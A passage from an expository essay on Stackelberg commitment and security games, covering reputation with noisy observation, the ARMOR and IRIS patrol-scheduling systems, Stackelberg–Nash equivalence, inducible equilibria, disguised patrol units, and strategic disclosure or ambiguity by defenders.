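The follower may also be unsure of the leader itself. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) argues that real followers always have some doubt about a leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so they have a reason to look at what it chose. Suppose the follower in Bagwell's game thinks there is a 2% chance that the leader has to produce Medium, perhaps because of a shortage of materials. If reports are 99% accurate, a report of Medium is now true about two times in three, so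 the follower should believe it, and a leader that is free to choose strictly prefers Large. In this game, the value of commitment returns in pure strategies as soon as the probability that the leader has to produce Medium exceeds the error rate, provided both are small.

### Reputation in place of inspection

Doubt about the leader's type can support commitment even if followers can't see its current choice at all. Suppose a long-lived leader plays Bagwell's game against a new follower each round. The followers know only what the leader did in earlier rounds, and they think there is a small probability that it is a committed type that always produces Large.

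Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that a sufficiently patient leader then earns at least nearly its Stackelberg payoff from committing to a pure action in every Nash equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 9*, based on counting the rounds in which followers fail to respond as the leader wants.

A follower answers with Medium only if it thinks the chance of Large is one half or less. If the leader then produces Large, followers using Bayes' rule at least double the probability they give to the committed type. A probability that starts at 1% can double at most six times without exceeding 100%. A leader that always produces Large therefore faces Medium in at most six rounds, however long the game lasts. It earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in all others.

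If the leader values each round at 99% of the one before, its average payoff is 4.88 in the worst case, when all six bad rounds come first. If followers start with a probability of only one in a million, there can be 19 bad rounds, and the average is still at least 4.65. The leader doesn't have to produce Large every round in equilibrium, but it can't earn less than it would by doing so.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later extended the argument to followers who observe past actions with noise. The extension also covers reputations for playing a mixed strategy, because each action is a noisy sign of the probabilities used to choose it.

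The guarantee is weaker when the leader faces one long-lived follower. The follower may suspect that the leader will produce Large only until the follower gives in, and will then punish it. In that case, a long record of Large doesn't persuade the follower to respond as the leader wants. Wolitzky notes that noise can help if the leader is much more patient than the follower, because when any signal can follow any action, the follower eventually learns how the leader reacts in every situation.

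Noise also makes reputations fade. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, show that a player whose actions are seen imperfectly can't permanently keep a reputation for behavior that would not be an equilibrium if its type were known. The reason resembles Bagwell's: after a long record of Large, followers attribute a report of Medium to error, so the leader can produce Medium now and then and earn 6. With 99% accurate reports, doing this in one round out of a hundred raises the share of Medium reports from 1% to just under 2%, which followers would need hundreds of rounds to notice. But as the lapses continue, evidence slowly accumulates until followers learn the leader's type.

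This is compatible with the earlier guarantee because a leader that discounts the future cares mostly about the early rounds, and its reputation may collapse much later. Wolitzky describes two ways reputation can last. In one, there is a small chance each round that a new leader of unknown type takes over, so followers never become certain of the leader's type. In the other, followers see only a limited record, so a leader can exploit them, wait until the record no longer shows the lapse, and build up trust again.

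### Policies that others can read only approximately

An agent whose policy others can read only approximately should ask whether they misread the policy itself or only its moves. Suppose Bagwell's leader binds itself to producing Large 99% of the time, and the follower can verify these odds exactly but still gets a report of the actual output that is only 99% accurate. A report of Medium leaves the follower indifferent, as before. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor, it always produces Small, and the leader earns 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 6 = 5.01. With 90% accurate reports, the leader can commit to Large 90% of the time and earn 5.1. Noise about the move now helps the leader, because the follower can't be sure when the leader has produced Medium. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) study zero-sum games in which the follower likewise knows the leader's odds but sees its action with noise,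 and show that an equilibrium always exists.

If the leader can't prove its odds, it has to compare commitment with secretly switching to Medium. Switching earns it 6 while the follower still expects Large and 4 once the follower knows. A commitment the follower can see earns it 5, so switching earns more on average only if it stays secret in more than half of all rounds. A permanent switch is unlikely to stay secret for long against a follower that keeps a record of 99% accurate reports, because two false reports of Medium in a row would occur only once in 10,000 pairs of rounds.

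The kind of error can matter more than how often it occurs. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer consider a follower that sometimes sees the leader's action exactly and otherwise sees nothing. In their example, the leader can keep its full advantage in pure strategies if the follower sees the action at least three quarters of the time. In Bagwell's matrix, half the time is enough. A leader that switched to Medium would then earn 4 when seen and 6 when unseen, for an average of 5, the same as it earns from Large. Because the follower never sees a wrong action, it can't dismiss an observation as an error. An inspection that often returns no answer but never a false one can therefore support a commitment that a 99% accurate report can't support in pure strategies.

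## Airport and air-marshal patrols that attackers can watch

Airport police can't cover every road and terminal at once, and an attacker can watch them for weeks before he strikes. Researchers model this problem as a Stackelberg security game. The defender has too few patrol units to cover every target, so she commits to a mixed strategy for placing them, which gives each target a coverage probability, the chance that a unit will be there during an attack. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, but not where the units will be on a given day. He strikes the target with the highest expected payoff for him. Both sides' payoffs depend only on which target he strikes and whether a unit covers it. Covering that target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the game need not be zero-sum, because the two sides may value targets differently.

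### One unit and two targets

Suppose the defender has one unit to guard two targets, A and B. The attacker gains 2 from striking an uncovered A, 1 from striking an uncovered B, and nothing from striking a covered target. The defender loses 1 if the attacker strikes an uncovered target and nothing otherwise.

If the unit is at A with probability c, it is at B with probability 1 − c. The attacker then expects 2(1 − c) from striking A and c from striking B, which are equal at c = 2/3.

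| Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Attacker's best target | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | A | −0.50 |
| 0.66 | 0.34 | A | −0.34 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | B | −0.68 |

When c is below 2/3, the attacker strikes A and the defender expects a payoff of −(1 − c), so she gains by covering A more. Above 2/3, he switches to B and she expects −c. She therefore does best by committing to cover A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, which earns her −1/3 if he breaks the tie by striking A. She can make him strictly prefer A by setting c slightly lower, for example at 0.66.

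Now suppose that she can't commit and he can't watch. As in the inspection game, both sides have to randomize, and each has to make the other indifferent. She again has to cover A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Let a be the probability that he strikes A. Placing the unit at A saves her a on average, and placing it at B saves her 1 − a, so she is indifferent only if a is 1/2. Wherever she puts the unit, he then strikes the other target half the time, so her expected payoff is −1/2.

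The defender uses the same coverage with or without commitment, so she gains from committing only because the attacker then chooses the better-guarded target every time.

She could secretly keep the unit at A every day, and would lose nothing to an attacker who trusted her odds and struck A. If he found out and she carried on, he would strike B and she would lose 1 each time. Secret play is better for her only if he knows about it in fewer than one third of attacks, or fewer than two thirds if discovery returns both sides to equilibrium play. Surveillance makes it hard to stay below either threshold, because under the announced odds the unit would spend ten days in a row at A less than 2% of the time.

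The coverage rule extends to any number of targets when each unit guards one of them. Let E be the lowest payoff the defender can hold the attacker to. A target that gives the attacker u when uncovered and v when covered gets coverage of (u − E)/(u − v) if u is above E, and none otherwise. In the example, E is 2/3, so a third target worth 0.5 to the attacker when uncovered would get no coverage.

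### What ARMOR and IRIS compute

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on this model in August 2007. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Software enlisted in airport security*, Erroll Southers, who worked for both the University of Southern California and the airport police, told airport officials about a thesis on the problem. The software, called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), first scheduled checkpoints on the roads into the airport. In November 2007, it also began assigning dog units to terminals.

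Pita, Jain and colleagues describe ARMOR in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. The police don't know whether they face a well-financed group or an amateur, so ARMOR uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the attacker may be one of several types, each with its own probability and payoffs. The payoffs depend on the damage an attack would do and the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. The game isn't zero-sum, partly because even a captured attacker may benefit from publicity. ARMOR looks for the mix that gives the police the highest average payoff when every type of attacker sees it and chooses its best response.

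With several types of attacker, the method from the inspection section needs a linear program for every combination of their actions. The dog-patrol game has four types, each of which can strike one of seven terminals or stay away, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. The police have up to 784 ways to place the dogs. ARMOR's solver treats the types separately within one larger program, and it solved this game within 80 seconds. The older method did not finish within 20 minutes once there were more than two types.

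ARMOR then draws each schedule at random from the mix. If there are two checkpoints to place at three sites, it might choose sites 1 and 2 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Officers can override the result if they have specific intelligence. Frequent overrides would change the odds, so ARMOR warns officers when they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one.

IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) applies the same approach to the US Federal Air Marshals, who fly undercover on commercial flights. The flights are the targets. A marshal has to fly a tour that returns to its starting point, so each marshal covers a set of flights, called a schedule. With tens of thousands of flights a day, there are far too many possible assignments to list, according to Tsai, Rathi and colleagues in *IRIS*. Payoffs depend only on whether the attacked flight has a marshal,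 so IRIS can work with coverage probabilities instead. Three guards at ten sites, for instance, have 120 possible placements but only ten coverage probabilities. Experts also can't enter payoffs for every flight by hand, so IRIS estimates them from attributes such as the number of passengers and the flight path. The air marshals began using IRIS on a limited basis in October 2009, according to Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*.

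### What the evaluations could measure

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) brings together evidence on ARMOR from models, laboratory games, police records and expert opinion. In the model, three dog units scheduled by ARMOR do better than six that choose terminals with equal probability. On one Friday, the police payoff was 1.37 with the three units and −1.47 with the six. This comparison assumes that the experts' payoffs are right and that attackers respond optimally. Choosing terminals with equal probability is also a weak baseline, because it ignores the value of the targets.

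In the laboratory, volunteers played pirates-and-treasure games in which they chose what to attack. Some knew nothing about the defender's odds, some knew them exactly, and others saw a limited sample. ARMOR's odds earned the defender more than equal odds in every condition. This is evidence that the method doesn't depend on perfect surveillance or perfectly rational attackers, though volunteers may behave differently from terrorists.

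Field evidence is harder to interpret. Officers at ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles by January 2009, and they found firearms in seven stops that month. Pita and colleagues point out that such finds don't come from a controlled experiment. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order. Afterwards, they had a larger budget and ran several, which they moved during the day. More checkpoints would probably have found more weapons under any schedule.

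Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints or how many attackers gave up their plans. Taylor and colleagues consider deterrence generally impossible to measure directly, because it consists of attacks that never happened. Switching ARMOR on and off to compare results would be impractical and possibly unethical. The evaluations also left out the expense of deployment and any delays to travelers. So the field data can't show how much the police gained from committing to the right odds rather than just being less predictable.

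Press coverage made ARMOR's existence public, but attackers still had to infer from what they saw how often the police used each checkpoint. In one shift that Pita and colleagues recorded, the police used one of five checkpoints 0% of the time in the first week and 14% in the next. An attacker who watched only the first week might have thought that road was safe. The previous section showed that this kind of error can weaken commitment, so it matters whether the defender's strategy still works against an attacker who has seen little or nothing.

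### When the defender needn't know whether she is watched

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) prove in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that in many security games, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy. Their theorem applies when the attacker strikes one target and any subset of a feasible schedule is also feasible, so that a patrol able to cover three targets may skip one or two of them. The Los Angeles airport meets the schedule condition because each unit covers a single target.

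In the two-target example, a defender who uses coverage (2/3, 1/3) expects −1/3 against an attacker who watches and −1/2 against one who doesn't watch and plays his equilibrium strategy. No other coverage does better against either attacker. If the attacker watches with probability w, the defender expects −1/2 + w/6, so she benefits from being easy to watch. In Conitzer's matrix from the first section, by contrast, a leader has to give up its Nash strategy to get the full value of commitment.

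The proof first compares the security game with a zero-sum version in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The value to her of covering a target is the probability of an attack there multiplied by how much coverage improves her payoff. Changing her payoffs alters that improvement, but rescaling the attack probabilities can cancel the change, so her equilibrium strategies are the same in both games. The proof then uses the fact that equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game hold the attacker to his lowest possible payoff.

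Her best commitment must hold the attacker to this minimum. If it left him more, she could switch to a strategy that holds him to the minimum, then reduce coverage of the targets he originally preferred until he preferred them again. Those targets would still have more coverage than under the original commitment, so she would earn more, and the original could not have been her best. For example, with an even split between A and B, the attacker expects 1, although she could hold him to 2/3. If she moves to 0.66 on A and 0.34 on B, he still prefers A, which is now better guarded. This works only if she can reduce coverage of one target without reducing it elsewhere, so patrols must be able to skip targets.

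A game can have several Nash equilibria, and players who follow different ones may do badly. Two drivers heading toward each other are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but not if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Korzhyk and colleagues show that this mismatch can't happen in a security game with a single attack, because its equilibria are interchangeable. Any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker. The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, while the defender's may vary, but only with the attacker's choice, so she can't pick the wrong equilibrium strategy.

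These results assume that an attacker who doesn't watch plays an equilibrium strategy, which requires him to know the defender's payoffs. If he doesn't know them and always strikes B, the defender loses an average of 2/3 per attack with coverage of (2/3, 1/3), compared with 1/2 with an even split. The theorem supports equilibrium play as a default against a rational opponent, but it doesn't guarantee that this is best against every opponent.

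### Tours that can't skip a flight

Air marshals don't meet the theorem's condition, because they have to fly complete tours. In principle, a marshal could fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but Korzhyk and colleagues note that the marshal would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on that leg, and attackers would have to believe it.

They give an example with one unit and two tours. One tour covers targets 1 and 2, and the other covers two targets that the attacker never wants to strike. The payoffs for the first tour are as follows.

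| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| **Target 2** | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |

The defender would much rather the attacker strike target 1. If she flies the first tour with probability x, he expects 5 − 3x from target 1 and 4 − x from target 2, so he strikes target 1 when x is at most 1/2. She earns 9.5 by committing to x = 1/2. Without commitment, she has no reason to guard targets that nobody attacks, so she always flies the first tour. He then strikes target 2, and she earns −2.

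Here she does need to consider whether he is watching. If he strikes target 2 without having watched, the even split earns her −2.5, which is 0.5 less than always flying the first tour. If he has watched, the even split earns her 11.5 more than always flying the first tour, so it is better whenever the chance that he watches is above 1/24, or about 4%.

Such conflicts seem to be rare. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. When the attacker struck one target and each schedule covered two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy generally failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games. The share fell to zero as they added more schedules. This is encouraging for the air marshals, who have many schedules to choose from and mostly fly ones that cover two flights.

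### Several attacks at once

The equivalence also fails if the attacker can strike several targets at once, even when each unit guards a single target. In another of their examples, the defender has one unit and three targets.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| **Target 2** | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
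| **Target 3** | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

An attack on target 1 is a disaster for the defender whether or not she guards it. If the attacker can hit only one target, her Stackelberg and Nash strategies both cover the three targets with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If he can hit two, the same coverage is still her best commitment. It makes him indifferent among the targets, and covering target 1 slightly more makes him attack the other two, so she can bring her payoff as close to −5 as she likes.

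Without commitment, her coverage can't influence where he strikes. Guarding target 1 saves her at most 1, while guarding either of the others saves her 3 if he strikes there. She therefore leaves target 1 unguarded and splits the unit's time evenly between targets 2 and 3. He always strikes target 1 and also strikes one of the others at random, so her expected payoff is −11 − 1.5 = −12.5.

If she uses the Stackelberg coverage against an attacker who isn't watching and strikes in this way, her payoff is about −12.8. Committing lowers her payoff by a third of a point if he isn't watching and raises it by 7.5 if he is, so she should commit here unless the chance of being watched is below about 4%. However, her strategy is no longer optimal in both cases.

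In some games, such as those where all targets are alike, the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide. In the random games, however, they differed far more often with two or three simultaneous attacks than with one, across a wide range of settings. For games where they differ, Korzhyk and colleagues suggest modeling the defender's uncertainty about whether the attacker can see her mixed strategy. They give the attacker a known probability of seeing it and find an equilibrium of this larger game, in which the defender's strategy may match neither the Stackelberg nor the Nash strategy.

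### Ties that the defender can't break

A small change in the odds, like the shift from 2/3 to 0.66 above, often lets the defender break the attacker's tie in her favor. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that this may be impossible when a patrol covers several targets together.

In one of their examples, a single patrol covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 or target 4 alone.

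| | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Target 2** | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| **Target 3** | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| **Target 4** | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

If the patrol covers the first three targets with probability x, the attacker's expected payoffs from them are 1 − 2x, 2 − 4x and 3 − 6x, respectively, and his expected payoff from target 4 is 12x − 8. At x = 1/2, he expects 0 from each of the first three and −2 from target 4. The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that he strikes target 2, which earns the defender 50. But he prefers target 3 if x is slightly lower and target 1 if it is slightly higher. His payoff from target 2 is always halfway between his payoffs from those two, so target 2 is never his single best choice. If he strikes target 1 or 3 at x = 1/2,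 the defender earns 0.

The proposed remedy is the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender considers only targets that some strategy can make the attacker's sole favorite, and finds her best commitment among them. If some targets always look identical to the attacker, she treats them as a group and assumes he picks the one that is worst for her. In the example, she sets x at 9/14. A slightly higher value makes target 4 his favorite (the game doesn't let him stay away), and she earns about 8.8, which is far less than 50 but achievable.

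Guo and colleagues also tested random games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five units, running 50 games in each of ten settings. Depending on the setting, the standard solution's expected payoff was higher than the defender could guarantee in 18% to 38% of games. In 4% to 14% of games, a different strategy would have guaranteed the defender more. These percentages may overstate the problem for air marshals, because each patrol covered 24 to 42 targets. The payoffs were also whole numbers between −5 and 5, which makes exact ties common.

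The example depends on such a coincidence. If both of the attacker's payoffs at target 2 were 0.1 higher, the defender could make it his single best target and earn almost 55. If they were 0.1 lower, he would never attack it, and she could earn no more than about 8.8. Experts can't estimate an attacker's payoffs this precisely, so a defender should be wary of any commitment that relies on such a narrow preference.

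If patrols can skip targets, the objection almost never applies, because the defender can slightly reduce coverage of the target she wants the attacker to strike and leave the others unchanged. Taylor and colleagues found that the police payoff from Los Angeles dog patrols differed little whether attackers broke ties in the police's favor, at random or against them. Whether port patrols can skip targets is less clear, since Korzhyk and colleagues assume they can, while Guo and colleagues model them as fixed routes. A defender who is unsure can compute the inducible solution instead of the standard one, and in Guo and colleagues' tests the two took almost the same time.

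## Police who conceal how many officers they have

In the standard security game, the attacker knows how many patrol units the defender has. Real police can hide some units with plain clothes or unmarked cars. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) examines whether police should do this or reveal their full strength and commit to a patrol plan. In its model, a disguised-resource security game, the defender can show fewer units than she has but not more.

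### Two patrol units that look like one

In the main example, a small police station protects three districts, A, B and C. It has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the other half, and only the police know how many they have on a given day. An attacker who strikes an unguarded district gains 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the police lose the same amount. If he strikes a guarded district, both sides get 0, so the game is zero-sum.

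Suppose the police reveal their strength every day and commit to coverage probabilities that the attacker can learn. With one unit, they split its time evenly between A and B. The attacker expects 12 × 1/2 = 6 from either and only 2 from C, so the police get −6.

With two units, the police could always guard A and B, but he would then strike C and they would lose 2. They do better by making all three districts equally attractive to him. To do this, they cover A and B with probability a each and C with probability c, where 2a + c = 2 and 12(1 − a) = 2(1 − c), which gives a = 7/8 and c = 1/4. He then expects 1.5 whichever district he strikes, and the police expect −1.5.

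Now suppose the police disguise the second unit whenever they have one. The attacker sees one unit every day, so he can't tell how strong the police are. On one-unit days the police still split their time between A and B, and on two-unit days they guard both. Striking A or B gains the attacker 6 on one-unit days and nothing on two-unit days, an average of 3, which is more than the 2 he would get in C. He therefore chooses A or B at random, and the police get 0 on two-unit days. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior, so this is an equilibrium.

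The result changes if the police gain 8 by catching an attacker in C. The attacker's payoffs are the same as before, so the open coverage still leaves him indifferent among the districts. The police now want him to strike C, and they can induce him to by guarding it slightly less than a quarter of the time. As that coverage approaches a quarter, their payoff approaches 8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5. Concealment still earns them 0, because an attacker who can't tell the two kinds of day apart never goes to C. If a capture in C is worth r, open commitment earns r/4 − 1.5 on two-unit days, so it does better than concealment when r is above 6.

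| | Reveal and commit, two-unit days | Conceal, two-unit days | Reveal and commit, all days | Conceal, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero-sum game** | −1.5 | 0 | −3.75 | −3 |
| **Capture in C worth 8** | 0.5 | 0 | −2.75 | −3 |

The police get 0.5 only if the attacker trusts them to stick to their coverage. Once he goes to C, they are tempted to keep a unit there every day and earn 8 each time. If he foresees this, revealing the second unit leads to the ordinary equilibrium between him and a two-unit force. The police earn −0.75 in that equilibrium, so they would do better to hide the second unit.

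Concealment is risky because an attacker who recognizes the plainclothes officers on a two-unit day will strike C, which nobody is guarding, and the police will lose 2. In the zero-sum game, hiding the unit is therefore better than revealing it as long as he recognizes the officers on fewer than three quarters (1.5/2) of those days.

### How close to zero-sum the game has to be

Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games of this kind, a force of any size does at least as well in every equilibrium with disguise as it would by revealing its size and committing. The two-unit force, for example, can't do worse with disguise because it could always use its open coverage, which holds the attacker to 1.5 whatever he does. It may do better, because the attacker has to choose a target without knowing which force he faces.

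Their other theorem covers forces close enough in size that they would all guard the same targets if the attacker knew their size and they couldn't commit. In that case there is an equilibrium in which each force patrols as if the attacker knew its size, and earns no more than it would from open commitment. The police station doesn't meet this condition, because a force has no reason to guard C until it has more than 1⅔ units, so a two-unit force would guard C but a one-unit force would not. The theorem also doesn't rule out other equilibria in which disguise helps.

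They generated random games with 20 targets and forces of one to eight units to find where the advantage shifts from open commitment to concealment. A weight between 0 and 1 set how closely the defender's payoffs mirrored the attacker's, with 1 making the game zero-sum. Averaged over 1,000 games, open commitment earned more at a weight of 0.9 and concealment earned more at 0.95. The shift came near 0.93. In separate tests on zero-sum games, concealment still performed well when the attacker misjudged payoffs by up to 20% or chose his target at random 20% of the time.

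Guo and colleagues argue that most security problems are close to zero-sum, which would explain why real police use secrecy so often. But 0.93 is a high threshold. The Los Angeles airport game, for example, wasn't zero-sum, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that each side may ignore the other's costs. Police who doubt that their losses closely match the attacker's gains can't assume that concealment is better.

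### Committing to a rule for what to disclose

This comparison changes two things. The police who "commit" reveal how many officers they have and bind themselves to a coverage plan, while the police who conceal do neither. The police could instead commit to a coverage plan for each kind of day and a rule for what they will reveal.

In the zero-sum game, for example, the police could announce that they will always show one unit, split its time between A and B when it is their only one, and guard both districts when they have two. The attacker would know this policy but not whether the police had one unit or two that day, and the police would average −3, as in the concealment equilibrium. When a capture in C is worth 8, the police could commit to full disclosure instead and average −2.75.

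A defender who can commit to a disclosure rule can always do at least as well on average as in the concealment equilibrium because, like any leader, she can announce the strategy she would have used in that equilibrium. The example therefore supports hiding the size of the force on a given day, but not hiding the policy. Even in the concealment equilibrium, the attacker can work out that strong forces disguise a unit.

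A defender can do better with a rule of disclosing only some of the time than with full disclosure or silence. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) shows this with air marshals. Suppose nine marshals protect 20 equally valuable flights, so each flight has a marshal with probability 0.45. If the attacker targets an unguarded flight, he gets 1 and the defender gets −2. If he targets a guarded flight, he gets −1 and she gets 1. If he stays away, both get 0. Without an announcement, he expects 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 from attacking, so he attacks, and she expects 0.45 − 2 × 0.55 = −0.65.

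Now suppose that once the attacker has boarded, the captain may announce that there is a marshal on the flight. The defender commits to having the captain do this on every guarded flight and on 9 out of 11 unguarded ones. Passengers then hear the announcement on 90% of flights, and it is true half the time. An attacker who hears it expects 0 from attacking, the same as from giving up, so he is willing to give up. If he hears nothing, he knows that the flight is unguarded and attacks. This happens on 10% of flights, so the defender's average payoff is −0.2, while the attacker's is still 0.1. She can make him strictly prefer to give up when he hears an announcement by having the captain make slightly fewer false ones. With false announcements on 80% of unguarded flights, her payoff falls only to −0.22.

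The same method works when the defender knows something about the targets. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a ranger who can guard one of four pastures. Two rhinos graze in separate lowland pastures on 55% of days and in separate mountain pastures on the rest. Only the ranger knows where they are each morning, and she guards one of the two occupied pastures at random. A poacher gains 2 from an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if she catches him at a rhino's pasture, and loses 0.5 if he finds no rhino. The ranger loses 10 for each rhino killed.

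If she says nothing, going to a lowland pasture earns him 0.05 on average, so he goes, and she gets −2.75. She can instead commit to sending one message on every mountain day and on 9 out of 11 lowland days, and a second message on the other lowland days. After the first message, he thinks the lowlands and mountains are equally likely, so he expects 0 from hunting and stays home. He hunts only after the second message, which she sends on 10% of days, and she averages −0.5.

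| | Say nothing | Always tell the truth | Commit to a partial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Air marshals** | −0.65 | −1.10 | −0.20 |
| **Ranger** | −2.75 | −5.00 | −0.50 |

The captain makes the announcement after the attacker has chosen a flight. If the attacker could hear it before choosing, information about the marshals' positions alone would not help the defender, according to Rabinovich and colleagues. The defender would need to know something else that the attacker doesn't, such as where the rhinos are when the attacker is a poacher.

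In zero-sum games, partial disclosure never helps the defender, because any information that is useful to the attacker hurts her. The two-guard example in the first section was zero-sum, so the leak that Xu and colleagues studied could only lower her payoff. For a single target in other games, let d₁ and d₀ be the defender's payoffs from an attack when the target is guarded and unguarded, and let a₁ and a₀ be the attacker's. If he expects a positive payoff from attacking, signaling helps her exactly when d₁a₀ is less than a₁d₀, which means she is more eager to prevent the attack than he is to carry it out. For the marshals, d₁a₀ is 1 and a₁d₀ is 2, so signaling helps. If he expects a negative payoff and the inequality is reversed, she can gain by luring him into an attack to catch him.

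### Why the attacker would believe the rule

Once the attacker trusts the captain's announcement, the defender is tempted to have it made on every flight. The attacker would then never attack, and the defender would get 0 instead of −0.2. If he discovered this, he would ignore the announcements and her payoff would return to −0.65. Cheating is therefore better for her only if he knows about it on fewer than 0.2/0.65, or about 31%, of the flights he boards.

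Guo and colleagues object that such models unrealistically require an attacker to learn the whole signaling rule through unlimited surveillance. The objection is serious for the air marshals, because to check the captain's odds an attacker would have to record many announcements and find out afterwards which flights had marshals. In the ranger's case, however, the sanctuary keeps public logs that let anyone check her messages later.

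Public logs are one way to make the rule believable. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check after the event, which courts or concern for reputation can enforce. One false announcement doesn't prove that the defender broke her rule, since the rule allows false announcements. She could avoid this problem by drawing each message with public randomness or a cryptographic coin flip, both of which the paper suggests for promises that involve chance. She would also have to reveal past deployments, though not today's.

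Police who hide a unit in the zero-sum game don't need any of this. Hiding it is already in their interest, so the attacker needs no proof to predict that they will.

### When secrecy or deception pays

*Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) examines whether a defender who moves first should disclose correct information about her defenses, incorrect information (deception) or none (secrecy). *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) explains that the answer depends on whether the defender has private information. If the attacker already knows her budget, costs and valuations, and telling the truth costs no more than hiding it, she should tell the truth, which gives her the usual advantage of a leader. If he is unsure what kind of defender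 he faces, secrecy or deception may be strictly better.

A defender may want to resemble one who interests attackers less, perhaps because her targets are less valuable or better guarded, or to distinguish herself from one who interests them more. The police station's strong force has a different reason for pretending to be weak, which is to draw attackers to A and B, where two units are waiting. A one-unit force might want to look stronger, but it has no second unit to show.

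If a defender guards her most vulnerable targets most heavily, an attacker can also identify those targets by watching her patrols. Zhuang and colleagues cite a model by Robert Powell in which the defender avoids this by ignoring vulnerability when she allocates her guards.

Secrets are harder to keep when the two sides meet repeatedly. Zhuang and colleagues let the defender choose each period between short-term spending, such as police patrols, and longer-lasting investments. If the attacker can see each period's choice at the start of the next, a deception can last only one period, because he compares the choice with what she told him and works out her type. If he can't see it, the deception may last longer, but he still learns from whether his attacks succeed.

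The police station shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose it has the same number of units every day and keeps using the concealment strategy. An attack on A or B always fails against two units and fails half the time against one. After one failure, the attacker thinks there is a two-thirds chance he faces two units, and his expected gain from A or B falls from 3 to 2, the same as from C. After a second failure it falls to 1.2, and he switches to C. In the original example, the number of units varies independently from day to day, so the attacker learns nothing about tomorrow's number from a failed attack today.

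Researchers disagree about how much the attacker's private information matters. Zhuang and Bier found that it didn't change the defender's preference for truthful disclosure in their model. *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System* argues that it can significantly affect how much the defender gains by exposing her defenses. Li and Zhu (2022), in *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry*, show that a leader can still gain by revealing partial information about her action when the follower privately knows his own payoffs.

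### Leaving the odds themselves vague

A defender can also commit to a range of odds without saying which she will use. In *The Value of Ambiguous Commitments in Multi-Follower Games*, Collina, Derr and Roth (2024) study leaders who commit to a set of mixed strategies this way. They assume followers are ambiguity-averse, meaning each follower chooses the response with the best worst-case payoff over the set.

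Announcing a set of mixed strategies instead of a single one can't help the leader against a single follower who is free to randomize. Any set the leader announces contains a mixed strategy to which the follower's cautious response is also an ordinary best response. The leader could have announced that strategy alone and done at least as well.

With two followers, vagueness can help the leader a great deal. *The Value of Ambiguous Commitment with Multiple Followers* (Derr, Collina and Roth, 2026) illustrates this with an inspector who oversees two farms, A and B, and can visit only one. A farm that complies earns 1. A farm that cheats earns 0 if he visits it and 4 if he visits the other farm. The inspector loses whatever the farms earn.

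Suppose the inspector visits A with probability p. Farm A prefers to cheat if 4(1 − p) is greater than 1, so it complies only if p is at least 3/4. Farm B complies only if p is at most 1/4, so no value of p makes both comply. When p is between 1/4 and 3/4, both cheat and together earn 4(1 − p) + 4p = 4. Outside this range, one complies and earns 1 while the other earns at least 3. The inspector therefore can't get more than −4.

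If the inspector says only that he will visit one of the two farms, each farm fears being visited. Cheating earns 0 in the worst case and complying earns 1, so both comply and the inspector gets −2. His gain from ambiguity grows without limit as the reward for undetected cheating increases. If that reward were 100, he would get −100 from his best precise announcement and still get −2 from the vague one.

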